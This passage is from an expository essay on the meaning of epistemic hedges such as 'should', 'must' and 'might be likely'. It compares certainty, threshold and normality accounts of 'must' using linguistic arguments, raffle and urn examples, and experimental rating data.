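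The first sentence may be acceptable even if "should" doesn't express a duty there, such as a seller's duty to deliver by Tuesday as promised. "The milk should have gone sour by now, but it hasn't" is also acceptable, and nobody has a duty to make milk go sour.

A better explanation is that "should" describes what happens if things go normally. Copley argues in *What should "should" mean?* that a speaker who uses "must" for an inference assumes that things work out normally, while a speaker who uses "should" does not. Silk defends a related view, which also covers duties, in *Weak and Strong Necessity Modals*: "must" claims that something is necessary in the actual world, while "should" leaves open whether it is. Both views allow a speaker to use "should" to say that a normal delivery would have arrived, and then add that this one didn't.

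If this is right, "should" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Suppose a shop's parcels arrive within three days 95% of the time, and yours was sent four days ago. Before you look outside, the chance that it has arrived is about 95%. If you hear about a postal strike, the chance might fall to 30%, and if you look and find nothing, it is zero. You can say "the parcel should be here by now" in all three cases, as long as you mention the strike in the second and the empty doorstep in the third.

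When a speaker adds nothing of the kind, a listener can still get a probability from "should", but it depends on how often things go normally. If there is a 90% chance of a normal delivery, normal deliveries are on time 95% of the time and disrupted ones 20% of the time, the listener should estimate

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875$$

If the postal service were less reliable, the same sentence would indicate a lower probability. This would explain Cariani's observation that people are more willing to accept "There should be beer in the fridge" when beer is more likely to be there. It may also be partly why people in Wark's survey disagreed on a value for "should".

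### Stacked hedges

People sometimes put one hedge inside another, as in "might be likely". Some earlier theories implied that the outer word adds nothing. Moss (2015) argues against this in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, using examples such as "Alice is a likely hire, and Bob might be a likely hire", which clearly describes the two candidates differently.

When one hedge is nested inside another, as in "might be probable", Moss thinks that the outer hedge often reflects how much evidence the speaker has. In one example, Liem's father has seen him wear a green shirt on 500 of the last 800 days, while a friend has seen him wear one on 5 of the last 8. Both should put the chance of a green shirt today at 62.5%, but the father can say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green, while the friend should say only that it "might be probable".

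Herbstritt and Franke explain such cases by applying the threshold rule twice. "Certainly likely" is true if the probability that "likely" is true reaches the cut-off for "certainly". Suppose you have seen four of the ten balls in an urn and three were red. If every possible mix of colours was equally plausible at the start, there is an 82% chance that the urn has at least six red balls, which is what "likely" requires. That is too low for "certainly likely". If you have seen eight balls and six were red, the share of red balls you saw is still 75%, but you know that the urn has at least six, so red is certainly likely.

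Kent had worried that the probabilities in stacked hedges would multiply. In a second urn game by Herbstritt and Franke, 150 people interpreted stacked hedges, and their answers don't fit multiplication. On average, they guessed 6.4 red balls out of 10 for "likely", 7.1 for "certainly likely" and 5.4 for "might be likely". Multiplying by the probability for "certainly" could never raise the number, because no probability exceeds 100%. If "might" is 40% and "likely" is 75%, "might be likely" should come to 30%, but people's guesses imply 54%.

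Listeners also inferred how much the speaker had seen. On average, they guessed that someone who said "certainly likely" had looked at 6.5 balls and someone who said "might be likely" had looked at 5.5. The amount of evidence also affects which single hedge people choose. Players who had seen six red balls out of eight mostly chose "probably", while those who had seen three out of four were almost evenly split between "probably" and "possibly".

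## Does "must" mean certainty?

In 1972 the linguist Lauri Karttunen pointed out that "John must have left" sounds weaker than "John left", even though it is the stronger claim in standard logic. Similarly, if you ask where your keys are, "They are in the kitchen drawer" is more reassuring than "They must be in the kitchen drawer." Logicians treat "must" as a word for necessity, so "John must have left" means that John has left in every possibility compatible with what is known. Since nobody can know something false, the actual situation is one of those possibilities, so John has left.

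Most linguists concluded that the English "must" expresses less than certainty. Von Fintel and Gillies call this view "the Mantra" and think it comes from confusing weak evidence with indirect evidence. If they are right, a chatbot that writes "must" when it is 97% sure has overstated its case, though on the majority view it may have chosen the correct word.

"Must" can change what a sentence claims, as questions show. In the game Mastermind, one player works out a hidden row of coloured pegs from the other player's hints. A player who asks "Do there have to be two reds?" wants to know whether the hints so far prove that there are two reds, not whether there are two. An older idea, which goes back to Kant and Frege, is that "must" adds nothing to the claim and only comments on the speaker's grounds, but this can't fully explain such questions.

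### Three conditions for "must"

Del Pinal puts the three main accounts into one notation. Let $p$ be the embedded claim, $E$ the evidence, and $N$ a set of assumptions that things are normal in relevant ways. von Fintel and Gillies defend the certainty account:

$$\text{must}(p) \text{ is true} \iff \Pr(p \mid E) = 1$$

Eric Swanson and Daniel Lassiter defend versions of the threshold account, on which the evidence only has to make the embedded claim very probable:

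$$\text{must}(p) \text{ is true} \iff \Pr(p \mid E) > \theta_{\text{must}}, \quad \text{where } \theta_{\text{must}} \text{ is high but less than } 1$$

Del Pinal defends the normality account, which develops a proposal by the linguist Angelika Kratzer:

$$\text{must}(p) \text{ is true} \iff \Pr(p \mid E, N) = 1$$

Kratzer's own version takes the most normal of the possibilities compatible with what is known and requires the embedded claim to be true in all of them. It doesn't mention probability, but the two versions are much the same because Del Pinal assumes a finite number of possibilities and gives a probability above zero to each one the evidence allows.

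Suppose you work in a windowless office and see colleagues come in with wet umbrellas. It is raining 99% of the times this happens, and the other 1% of the time a film crew is spraying fake rain outside. On the certainty account, "It must be raining" is false because the evidence leaves a 1% chance of fake rain. On the threshold account, the sentence is true if the cut-off is 95%. On the normality account, it is true if fake rain counts as abnormal, because it is raining in all the normal cases.

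The assumptions in $N$ are what the people in a conversation take for granted, for example that a shop keeps the opening hours on its website. They have to believe these assumptions but don't have to be certain of them, and the assumptions can be false. If a film crew did wet the umbrellas, "It must be raining" was true on the normality account even though it wasn't raining. The threshold account also allows this, but the certainty account doesn't.

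### The ball in box C

Chris has lost her ball and knows for certain that it is in box A, B or C. She looks in A and B, finds them empty, and says, "So it must be in C." Her evidence proves the claim, and "must" doesn't sound weak, as the certainty account predicts.

The sentence is also true on the threshold account, since a probability of 1 is above any cut-off. But on that account it is hard to explain why Chris would choose "must". "So it's almost certain that it's in C" would be odd, because it suggests a doubt that her evidence has removed. If "must" meant roughly "almost certain", it should sound odd too. von Fintel and Gillies (2021), in *Still going strong*, compare this to saying only that the best pizza places in town serve wine when you know that they all do.

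Lassiter answers that Chris uses "must" to show that she has inferred where the ball is, which "certain" wouldn't show. von Fintel and Gillies reply that "so" already shows this, yet "must" is as natural as the plain statement. Their reply isn't conclusive, because people often mark the same thing twice. The threshold account could also let the cut-off rise to 1 when people are making deductions. That gives the right result, but it makes the threshold account the same as the certainty account in these cases.

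The normality account needs no such change. People who check a shop's hours online rely on assumptions that could be wrong, whereas a deduction relies on little besides its premises and logic. In a deduction, $N$ therefore contains nothing open to doubt, and the condition is the same as on the certainty account. The normality account does require listeners to work out which assumptions the speaker is making. Von Fintel and Gillies object that if "must" were sometimes weak and sometimes strong, listeners would often be unable to tell which was meant.

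Von Fintel and Gillies also give an argument with "must" in a premise. Suppose we accept that if Carl is at the party, Lenny must be there too, and we then see Carl there. It seems to follow that Lenny is there. But if "must" is weaker than a plain statement, the premises establish only that Lenny is very probably there, or that he is there if things are normal. Lassiter accepts this and thinks the conclusion only nearly follows. Von Fintel and Gillies respond that people notice no difference between concluding that Lenny "is" there and concluding that he "must be", so a theory on which only one of these follows has to explain why everyone misses the difference.

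### "I only said it must be raining"

Suppose Alex says "It must be raining", and Billy opens the curtains, sees that it isn't, and says, "You were wrong." If Alex had used "might" or "should" instead, "I only said it might be" or "I only said it should be" would be a reasonable defence. But "I only said it must be raining" is absurd. von Fintel and Gillies compare it to "I only ate all of the cookies." We use "only" with a word when we could have said something stronger, so the oddity suggests that nothing is stronger than "must".

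Lassiter disputes the comparison. To him, "I only said it was 99.9% certain" sounds bad as well. If so, any very strong claim would be hard to back away from, and the example would be little evidence about whether "must" means certainty. Von Fintel and Gillies find the sentence acceptable. Since each side's judgement supports its own theory, it helps to ask people with no stake in either.

Del Pinal and Brandon Waldon ran experiments in which people read short dialogues. In each, a speaker made a claim, such as that it was raining, which turned out to be false. The speaker then insisted on having been right, strictly speaking, and people rated how justified this was. They found it significantly less justified when the original claim used "must" than when it used "98% certain".

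Del Pinal and Waldon also tested "at least 98% certain", because a defender of the threshold account could explain this result by what "98% certain" implies. It may suggest "and no more than 98%", which would draw attention to the remaining 2% and make the claim easier to defend later. Adding "at least" removes that suggestion, yet people rated the two phrases about the same, and both significantly better than "must". This is strong evidence against treating "must" as another way to say "almost certain".

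Whether the normality account passes the test is less clear. On this account, if Alex relied on a weather website that is normally right, the original claim was true, so Alex's defence should be correct. Del Pinal's explanation is that people who say "must" commit themselves to believing the embedded claim, because they believe both the evidence and the assumptions it follows from. People who say "98% certain" don't, since someone with one ticket in a large lottery can be almost certain of having lost without quite believing it. But "I believe it's raining" also commits the speaker to a belief, and "I only said I believed it was raining" seems a good defence. The certainty account has a simpler explanation, that Alex's claim was false.

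### Why it is odd to say "must" while looking at the rain

Someone watching rain pour down can say "It's raining," but "It must be raining" would sound strange. This is a problem for the certainty account, since the evidence could hardly be better. The other two accounts seem to explain this easily. If "must" is weaker than a plain statement, using it suggests that the speaker isn't in a position to make the plain statement, which is absurd when she can see the rain.

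However, this explanation would rule out proper uses of "must". Suppose Billy sees people come in with wet umbrellas and knows that rain is the only possible cause. She can say either "It's raining" or "It must be raining". If choosing "must" suggested that she couldn't make the plain statement, "must" would be misleading here. Von Fintel and Gillies think that a plain statement is acceptable whenever "must" is, so the explanation would imply that people can never properly use "must".

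They propose instead that "must" signals indirect evidence. Billy is equally sure in both situations, but in one she sees the rain and in the other she has to infer it. To make this precise, they separate the speaker's direct information from what follows from it. Let $K$, which they call the kernel, be the set of claims that the speaker has as direct information, and treat each claim as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Then "must $p$" has two conditions:

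- It is appropriate only if $K$ does not settle $p$.
- If it is appropriate, it is true if and only if $\bigcap K \subseteq p$, which means that the claims in $K$ together entail $p$.

In the simpler of their two definitions, $K$ settles $p$ if a single claim in $K$ entails $p$ or rules it out. Direct information can therefore entail $p$ without settling it, because several claims in $K$ may entail $p$ only when combined.

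| What Billy sees | Her direct information | Does one claim alone entail rain? | Do the claims together entail rain? | "It must be raining" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet umbrellas | The umbrellas are wet; umbrellas get wet only if it is raining | No | Yes | Natural and true |
| Pouring rain | It is raining | Yes | Yes | Odd |

On their other, stricter definition, $K$ settles $p$ only if any two situations that match on the truth of every claim in $K$ also match on the truth of $p$. Suppose Billy knows directly that Alex painted a still life with apples and bananas. That claim alone entails that Alex painted bananas, so "Alex must have painted bananas" should sound odd on the simpler definition. It should be fine on the stricter one, because the claim about apples and bananas is false both if Alex painted only bananas and if Alex painted nothing, yet Alex painted bananas in only the first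 case. Von Fintel and Gillies don't choose between the definitions because intuitions about such cases are unclear.

Trustworthy reports count as direct information, so someone who has read the date in a history book wouldn't say "The Battle of Hastings must have been fought in 1066." Seeing something may provide only indirect information, so someone watching an orchestra through soundproof glass could say "They must be playing Mozart", because they can see the players but can't hear them.

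The same pattern appears with "can't". It is odd to say "It can't be raining" while looking at bright sunshine, but not when people come in folding their parasols. Von Fintel and Gillies also use "can't" to argue against weak accounts. If "must" leaves a small chance that the embedded claim is false, "can't" should leave a small chance that it is true. Someone who is asked whether it's possible that the keys are in the drawer could then answer, "Yes, but they can't be." Nobody would say this, and the normal answer is "No, they can't be", which rules the possibility out.

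The proposal's main weakness is that it doesn't explain why "must" carries this signal. von Fintel and Gillies found the signal in every language they looked at, which suggests it isn't an accident of English vocabulary. They wanted to derive it from general principles of conversation but couldn't find a way, so they made it part of the word's meaning.

### Is the claim unknown, or only inferred?

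"Direct" evidence is also hard to define. *Must φ is felicitous only if φ is not known* (Goodhue, 2017) gives an example about two cooks. Phil has made chicken and peas, checks that both are done, and sees that the table is set. If his daughter asks whether dinner is ready, it would be odd for him to say "Dinner must be ready." In a second version, Phil has gone out and left his friend Meryl to finish the cooking. She makes the same observations but doesn't know whether he had also planned a salad, and the sentence sounds natural from her. It is unclear why the same observations should count as direct evidence for Phil but indirect evidence for Meryl.

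Goodhue thinks the difference is that Phil knows dinner is ready and Meryl doesn't. On this view, people can use "must" only when they don't know that the embedded claim is true. This also covers a case in which the speaker is looking at rain. Hillary has been told that a film crew will make fake rain outside her office from 5 pm. At 4:52 she sees rain through the window, and it is natural for her to say "It must be raining." She sees what anyone would see on a wet day, but she can't ignore the possibility that the crew has started early.

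In another of Goodhue's examples, two professors are grading exams. The first has graded three out of five and the second 30 out of 50. Both can say, for any given student, whether they have graded that student's exam, but only the first has the total in mind. "I must have graded more than half by now" sounds natural only from the second. She could work out the total from what she knows, but she hasn't done so.

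Unlike the indirectness signal, Goodhue's rule may follow from how people converse. If people make plain statements only about what they know, and "must" is weak as Kratzer proposed, then a speaker who chooses "must" implies that she doesn't know. But the rule conflicts with some ordinary exchanges. Someone who has just seen the wet umbrellas can answer "Do you know if it's raining?" with "Yes, it must be", though by Goodhue's rule the "yes" and the "must" contradict each other. Mandelkern (2018), in *What 'Must' Adds*, makes the same objection with a speaker who says John must be at home and then adds that she knows for sure he is there, because he is bedridden.

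The ball in box C is a problem too, since Chris knows where it is. Goodhue proposes that English has a separate "deductive must", which concerns only what follows from premises the speaker has stated. Spanish provides some support. In Goodhue's examples from Spain, Hillary would use *debe de* for her "must", while someone laying out a proof would use *tiene que*. Von Fintel and Gillies reply that it would be arbitrary to set the deductive cases aside just because they don't sound weak. The Spanish examples are a better reason to set them aside, but they don't show that the English word has two meanings.

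Von Fintel and Gillies accept that what counts as direct evidence depends on the context. A beginner following a complicated recipe step by step can look at the sauce and say "It must be ready", while an expert who sees the same sauce would just say "It's ready." They argue that we should work out which evidence is direct partly from where "must" sounds right. This makes their account hard to refute, but in difficult cases we can't use it to predict whether "must" will sound odd. Goodhue's rule does better here, because we can usually judge whether someone knows something without considering how "must" sounds.

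### Does the listener need to see the argument?

Mandelkern accepts that "must" signals indirect evidence but thinks this follows from a rule that people should use "must" only if their listeners can tell what their argument is. For example, suppose Mark's rabbit, Patch, sometimes climbs into her hay box, and he hears snuffling from it as he leaves for work. At work, a colleague who knows nothing about the box asks how Patch is. "She's great. She must have gotten into the hay box this morning" is a slightly strange answer, although Mark's evidence is indirect. The answer is fine if he mentions the snuffling. The plain statement "She got into the hay box" is fine with or without an explanation.

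Mandelkern tested the rule in an online experiment and analysed the answers of 273 native English speakers. They read that Scott asks Mark whether he will be free to go fishing in the first week of September. Mark answers that he is off work that Monday, either in a plain statement or with "must", "should" or "might", and then asks where Scott would like to go. In half of the versions, Mark first gives the reason that the Monday is Labor Day. Each participant saw all four wordings, each randomly shown with or without the reason, and rated how natural the answer was from 0 to 100.

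"Must" scored 57 without the reason and 75 with it. The reason changed the other ratings much less, raising the plain statement by about 9 points and "should" by about 6, and lowering "might" by about 3. This supports the rule, although a rating of 57 means that many people didn't find "must" without a reason very unnatural. The experiment also used only one scenario, about the speaker's own work schedule. People usually know their schedules, which may also have made "I must be off work" puzzling to participants.

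If the rule is right, it may explain why "must" is odd when the speaker is looking at the rain. Mandelkern reasons as follows:

1. Someone who says "It must be raining" is asking listeners to accept that it is raining.
2. By the rule, she is asking them to accept it because of an argument they can all identify.
3. Giving an argument is pointless if the conclusion follows too obviously, as in "I see Patch in her box, so she's in her box."
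4. Speakers should offer their best argument, and the best argument of someone looking at the rain is that she can see it.
5. That argument is too obvious to be worth giving, so she shouldn't use "must".

This derivation doesn't require "must" to be weak or indirectness to be part of the word's meaning. Von Fintel and Gillies reply with a story about Sherlock Holmes, whom the police have hired to narrow down a list of suspects. He reads his notebook of clues, which he never shows anyone, and says, "The gardener can't be the murderer. It must be the butler or the driver." Nobody else knows his argument, but both sentences sound natural and still signal that he worked out the answer indirectly. If the signal remains when listeners have no access to the argument, a rule about shared arguments can't be its source.

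The Holmes and Mark cases together suggest that listeners usually want a reason for a "must" but will do without one if they trust the speaker. The police at least know that Holmes has an argument and roughly where it comes from, but this probably isn't enough to explain why they accept his "must". Mark's colleague can also guess that Mark had some reason for his remark about Patch, yet the remark sounds strange.

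Mandelkern's idea about obvious arguments explains something that the definition of direct information doesn't. Del Pinal repeats his example of someone who has two bags of marbles, one with two marbles and the other with three. "So I must have five marbles" sounds odd, although neither bag's count entails the total by itself. With 26 bags of at least seven marbles each, "So I must have at least 182 marbles" is fine, because the longer calculation leaves the listener something to work out. But obviousness can't be the full explanation either, because "must" is natural when concluding that a ball which isn't in A or B is in C, and that conclusion is also obvious.

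### From "must" to a number

In Wark's survey, analysts most often put "must" at 80%. The certainty account can still be right, because a speaker can claim certainty and be mistaken, and a sensible listener allows for that. Suppose people are wrong once in a hundred times when they report what they saw, and once in ten when they infer something from indirect evidence. A listener who knows this should put "It's raining" at 99% and "It must be raining" at 90%, even if both sentences claim certainty. As von Fintel and Gillies point out, a claim can be more likely to be false without having a weaker meaning. Claims about "every" member of a group are risky too, but nobody concludes that "every" means "almost every". Speakers can also reveal a doubt by insisting that they have none, as some do when they say "I have no doubt that he'll be here soon."

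On the normality account, the listener has to consider how likely it is that the speaker's assumptions are true:

$$\Pr(p \mid E) = \Pr(N \mid E) + \Pr(\text{not } N \mid E) \times \Pr(p \mid E, \text{not } N)$$

If there is an 80% chance that the assumptions hold, and a 50% chance of rain if they don't, the chance of rain is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is again 90%. On the threshold account, 90% could be a typical probability above the cut-off. All three accounts are therefore compatible with a 90% reading, so asking people what percentage "must" conveys can't decide between them. Sentences in which speakers admit they could be wrong, such as "It must be, but I'm not certain", are better evidence. People do write them, even though they should sound like contradictions if the certainty account is right.

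## Why can "must" sound odd when a small risk is known?

When someone writes "It must be, but I'm not certain", we can't tell how large the doubt is. In a raffle, everyone can work out the exact risk. Daniel Lassiter therefore tested "must" with a story in which Bill and 999 other people each buy one ticket in a 1,000-ticket raffle. The winner was drawn last night, but nobody will hear who won until this evening. Participants read a sentence about Bill and chose "Agree" or "Disagree".

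Von Fintel and Gillies report that 58% agreed that Bill "must not have won", while 92% of those asked about the possibility agreed that he could have won. The plain statement "Bill did not win" got slightly more agreement than the "must" sentence. "We know that Bill did not win" and "It is certain that Bill did not win" got less.

The view that "must" claims certainty has to explain why most people accepted it when they knew Bill had a chance. The view that it claims only a high probability has to explain why 42% rejected it, since 99.9% should be high enough for anyone.

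Lassiter concluded that at least half of the participants were inclined to accept both that Bill must have lost and that he could have won. The percentages do overlap by that much (58 + 92 − 100 = 50). But different people judged the two sentences, and von Fintel and Gillies object that one answer may affect the other. Someone who has just agreed that Bill could have won may no longer want to say that he must have lost. Giuseppe Ricciardi, Rachel Ryskin and Edward Gibson (2020) had the same people judge both sentences and, according to von Fintel and Gillies, Lassiter's result didn't hold up. They presented this experiment as a conference poster, which is weaker evidence than a full paper, but the result suggests that many people who accept "must" overlook Bill's chance of winning rather than judge it compatible with "must".

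Philosophers disagree about whether even the plain statement is acceptable. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries*, considers a ticket with one chance in 20 million. He thinks we can say "It's probably a loser" or even "It's quite certain that it's a loser", but not "It's a loser." Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, imagine that Miriam has one of 2,000 tickets and plans to rely on it instead of saving for retirement. They find it perfectly reasonable for a friend to tell her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" Miriam can answer that her ticket is as good as anyone's, but almost any claim can be challenged in this way. If she says that her car is parked around the block, someone can ask whether a thief has taken it. The disagreement may be explained by the purpose of the remark, since one chance in 2,000 makes no difference to advice about retirement but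 matters if the question is which ticket won.

### If Bill must have lost, who won?

Suppose "must" requires a probability above 0.99. Only one ticket wins, so for any $k$ tickets

$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ lost}) = 1 - \frac{k}{1000}$$

The chance that Bill lost is 0.999, so "Bill must have lost" is true, and the same goes for everyone else. It is also true that any nine of them must all have lost, since the chance of that is 0.991. But for ten people the chance is exactly 0.99, which isn't above the cut-off, so it is false that they must all have lost. For all 1,000 the chance is zero. A speaker could therefore truly say of each person that he or she must have lost, while knowing that one of them won.

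This is a version of the lottery paradox. *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, describes the paradox for beliefs. Suppose it is rational to believe anything that is probable enough, and also rational to combine such beliefs into a single belief. Then it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose, even in a lottery guaranteed to have a winner. Some philosophers give up the first assumption, and others weaken the second. The threshold account of "must" has to give up the second.

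It is often sensible to be confident in each of several claims without being confident that they are all true. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a gala with 98 guests who have accepted the invitation, each with an independent 1% chance of not showing up. The host can be confident that any given guest will come, but the chance that they all come is only $0.99^{98}$, or about 37%. "Must" seems to work differently, because if Bill must have lost and Mary must have lost, it seems to follow that both must have lost.

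The certainty and normality accounts guarantee this, because if two claims each have a probability of 1, so does their conjunction. They also explain why "Bill must have lost" can sound wrong. On the certainty account, it is false because Bill had a chance of winning. On the normality account, it could be true only if people assumed that Bill's ticket doesn't normally win. But any reason to assume this would apply equally to the other 999 tickets, and if no ticket normally wins, the raffle has no normal outcome.

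A defender of the threshold account can raise the cut-off, which Lassiter allows to vary with context. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets, a cut-off of 0.999 means that "must have lost" is no longer true of anyone. But 10,000 tickets would require a cut-off of 0.9999, and $n$ tickets would require $1 - 1/n$. Selling more tickets makes it more probable that Bill lost, so it is hard to see why it should also raise the standard for saying that he must have lost.

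### A robot and an urn of marbles

Del Pinal compares two ways of drawing a marble that nobody has seen yet. In the first, someone draws at random from an urn with 95 white marbles and five black ones. "It's almost certain that the marble is white" is fine, but "The marble must be white" sounds odd. In the second, half the marbles are black, but a state-of-the-art robot draws the marble and is designed to pick white ones. "The marble must be white" now sounds natural, even to people who know that such robots aren't perfect.

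If a robot and a random draw each produce a black marble 5% of the time, the probability of white is 95% in both cases, so no probability cut-off for "must" can separate them. The normality account can, because a black marble means the robot has malfunctioned but is a normal result of a random draw.

Real uses of "must" fit this pattern too. Many of the examples in *The weakness of must* (Lassiter, 2014) come from family historians on the internet. One of them found a woman in the 1880 census living with her mother, brothers and daughter, and concluded that the father "must have died before 1880". He might have been working away from home or have left the family, and the chance of this is surely more than one in a thousand. Yet "must" sounds better here than in the raffle. Lassiter thinks the writer means that no other good explanation comes to mind. On the normality account, the writer assumes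 that a living father would normally be listed with his family.

If this is right, a rule that assigns "must" to every claim above 95% will sometimes produce the wrong word, because whether "must" fits depends on the source of the remaining doubt.

Another possible explanation is that odds alone don't give an argument about Bill in particular. Mandelkern's rule is that listeners should be able to tell what the speaker's argument is. As it stands, the rule doesn't cover this case, because everyone in the raffle knows the odds. It would also have to require that the argument distinguish Bill's ticket from the others. The odds can't do that, because they are the same for every ticket, including the one that won.

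### When the evidence is about one case

Experimental evidence suggests that this distinction matters. In *Epistemic Modals and Alternative Possibilities*, Turri had 350 people read about Seth, who has just handed in a university paper. In one version, a computerised analysis shows that 95% of all students plagiarise their final papers. In the other, it shows that Seth's paper is 95% likely to be plagiarised. Each person rated one sentence from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

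| Sentence | 95% of students plagiarise | Seth's paper is 95% likely to be plagiarised |
|---|---|---|
| Seth plagiarised his paper | 3.71 | 5.40 |
| Seth must have plagiarised his paper | 3.81 | 5.09 |
| Seth might not have plagiarised his paper | 5.00 | 3.39 |
| It's possible that Seth did not plagiarise his paper | 5.24 | 4.89 |

People accepted "must" when the 95% was about Seth's own paper, but not when it was about students in general. They also gave a slightly higher probability of plagiarism in the first case (82%, compared with 76%), but Turri found that this difference didn't explain the effect on "must". In another experiment, people had to choose between saying that Seth "must" have plagiarised and that he "might not" have. 54% chose "must" when the evidence was about his own paper, compared with 24% when it was about students in general.

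The results with general evidence fit the normality account, because an honest student is not abnormal, but those with specific evidence fit it less well. If the analysis works properly and gives a 95% chance, the other 5% remains even when everything is normal, so "must" should still be false. Perhaps people took the 95% to mean that the program had found plagiarism and is right 95% of the time. In that case, if Seth were honest, the program would have made an error, which is more like the robot picking a black marble.

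Turri also found that people accept "must" at surprisingly low probabilities. He had 631 people read that a new phone was 95%, 80% or 65% likely to have spyware. The average ratings for "Tracy's smartphone must have spyware" were 5.25, 4.64 and 4.39, respectively, all significantly above neutral. Taken at face value, these ratings would put the cut-off for "must" below 65%, lower than the 70 or 75% that people typically give for "likely".

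But the ratings for the plain statement "Tracy's smartphone has spyware" were 5.36, 5.03 and 4.75, and these don't show that "has" means "is at least 65% likely to have". People who tick "slightly agree" may only mean that they think the statement is more likely true than false. Ratings like these can show that one kind of evidence supports "must" better than another, but not the minimum probability "must" requires. The same caution applies to the 58% in Lassiter's raffle, where people also accepted the plain statement.

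### Is "must" looser than "know"?

Von Fintel and Gillies have to explain why people in the raffle accepted "must" more often than "know" or "certain", since they hold that "must" is at least as strong as either. They suggest that people use "must" more loosely. They compare "The villagers are asleep" with "All the villagers are asleep". We accept the first even if the baker is awake, but not the second. Yet someone who said the first and then learns that the baker is awake will usually concede that, strictly speaking, not all of the villagers are asleep. In the same way, people might ignore Bill's one chance in a thousand when they judge "must", but not when they judge "know".

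Turri's results don't show this difference. In one experiment, 150 people rated both whether Seth's professor knows that Seth plagiarised and whether "it must be that" he did. With specific evidence, "knows" averaged 4.84 and "must" 4.57. With general evidence, they averaged 3.23 and 2.96. Turri hypothesises that people say "must" when they think the available information is enough for someone to know. The strong correlation between the two ratings supports this but doesn't show which judgement comes first, and his statistical model also fitted the data when he reversed the direction.

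Lotteries may be a special case because people are used to saying "You never know" about them. In *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, Turri (2016) gave 209 people a story about Janice, who has either a lottery ticket or a French beret. They rated whether she knows that the ticket is a loser, or that the beret contains a certain fibre.

| Janice's evidence | She knows about the ticket | She knows about the beret |
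|---|---|---|
| 99% of all such items have the property | 3.24 | 4.75 |
| Her own item is 99% likely to have it | 4.62 | 5.55 |

People put the ticket's chance of losing at about 98% with either kind of evidence, but they tended to say that Janice knows only when the evidence was about her own numbers. They were also more willing to say that she knows about the beret than about the ticket. If lotteries make people reluctant to say "know", the gap between "know" and "must" in Lassiter's raffle may partly reflect that reluctance rather than a general difference in how loosely people use the two words.

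An earlier study that Turri reviews is closer to Del Pinal's comparison of the robot and the urn. When a woman held a ticket with one chance in ten million of winning, 20% of people said she knew it had lost. When she had heard the winning numbers from a newscaster who had one chance in ten million of misreading them, 66% said she knew. About nine in ten people in each group agreed that the ticket could still be a winner. The normality account would predict the same difference for "must", because misreading a number is an error, while a winning ticket is one of the ways a lottery can turn out.

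### "It must be, but it might not be"

Speakers can also mention the risk, as in "It must be raining, but it might not be", which sounds contradictory. The account on which "must" claims certainty predicts this, but so do the weaker accounts, as long as "might not" is true exactly when "must" is false. A better test is to replace "might" with "it's possible", which is plausibly true whenever the chance is above zero.

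Del Pinal and Waldon did this in experiments with short stories, such as one about a vintage bicycle from a garage sale. The table shows what the accounts predict if "certain" requires a probability of 1.

| Sentence | Certainty account | Threshold and normality accounts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bike must be from the 60s, but it's possible that it isn't | Contradictory | Consistent | Significantly better than the other two |
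| The bike must be from the 60s, but it might not be | Contradictory | Contradictory | As bad as "must be, but it isn't" |
| The bike is certain to be from the 60s, but it's possible that it isn't | Contradictory | Contradictory | As bad as "must be, but it isn't" |

The ratings match the weaker accounts, and reversing the two halves of each sentence made no difference. The second row also bears on a dispute that Karawani and Waldon describe. Some theorists hold that the counterpart of "must" is "may", not "might". On that view, "might" is weaker than "may", so "must be, but might not be" should be consistent, but people rated it as a contradiction.

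People write sentences like the one in the first row without prompting from linguists. In Lassiter's collection, a car seller whose old Mustang's odometer shows 38,000 miles writes that "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". A gamer concedes that an unstable overclock (running a computer faster than its rated speed) could be crashing his game, but calls this "highly unlikely" and concludes, "There must be some other cause." Von Fintel and Gillies promised in 2010 that "must" would sound horrible next to any phrase that leaves open a small chance of being wrong. They now admit that the promise was rash and these examples are more or less acceptable.

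They defend the certainty account by arguing that the possibilities under consideration change partway through each speaker's remarks. The seller ignores remote possibilities when he says "must", then considers them again when he adds "I don't know for sure". The gamer does the reverse, mentioning a remote possibility and then ignoring it. On this view, each half is acceptable when the speaker says it, but nobody can maintain both at once.

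Del Pinal objects that this explanation should also make the other two sentences in the table acceptable. If people can change which possibilities count without saying so, they should be able to make sense of "It's certain, but it's possible that it isn't". Loose use has the same problem. If people interpret "must" loosely enough to allow a small risk, "must be, but might not be" should also sound better, but it doesn't. He adds that people often say "absolutely certain", which suggests that plain "certain" is itself fairly loose. His objection is the strongest argument against the certainty account because it relies on a pattern of ratings, not on one linguist's judgement of one sentence.

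### Where the experts disagree

Von Fintel and Gillies try to show that the possibilities really do change by looking for sentences that prevent the change. One test is to ask the speaker, "Given that you're not certain, do you still think that it must be?" They think the speaker can take back the "must" or insist on it, but can't just repeat "It must be, but I'm not certain." Another test is to start with "although". They think "Although I don't know for sure, it must be 138,000" sounds bad. Both reviewers of their paper disagreed with both judgments.

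Del Pinal gives a contrary example. He finds it acceptable to say that a judge "thinks that although Cain must be the murderer", it is strictly possible that he isn't. He finds the sentence odd if it ends with "he might not be" instead.

Both reviewers did agree with von Fintel and Gillies about a rule for medical tests. Test A is cheap but often shows only that a patient is more or less likely to have a disease. Test B is definitive but very expensive. An insurance company could allow Test B only if Test A shows that the disease is "not certain" but that the patient "likely has it". The rule makes no sense if we replace "likely has it" with "must have it", but on the threshold account it should make sense for patients who very probably have the disease.

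The normality account, however, explains this as well as the certainty account does. An uncertain result from Test A remains uncertain even if the test has worked perfectly, as with the marbles in the urn. Assuming that things are normal therefore doesn't make it certain that the patient has the disease, so "must" sounds odd.

A different medical case could help decide between the two accounts. Suppose a test is always right when the laboratory handles the sample properly, but laboratories occasionally mix up samples. After a positive result, a doctor might say, "It's not certain that she has the disease, but she must have it." This should sound contradictory if the certainty account is right, but acceptable if the normality account is right, since a mixed-up sample is abnormal. Trained linguists disagree about so many of these sentences that an experiment would be more convincing than another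 expert's opinion.

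## What numbers do language models give for hedges?

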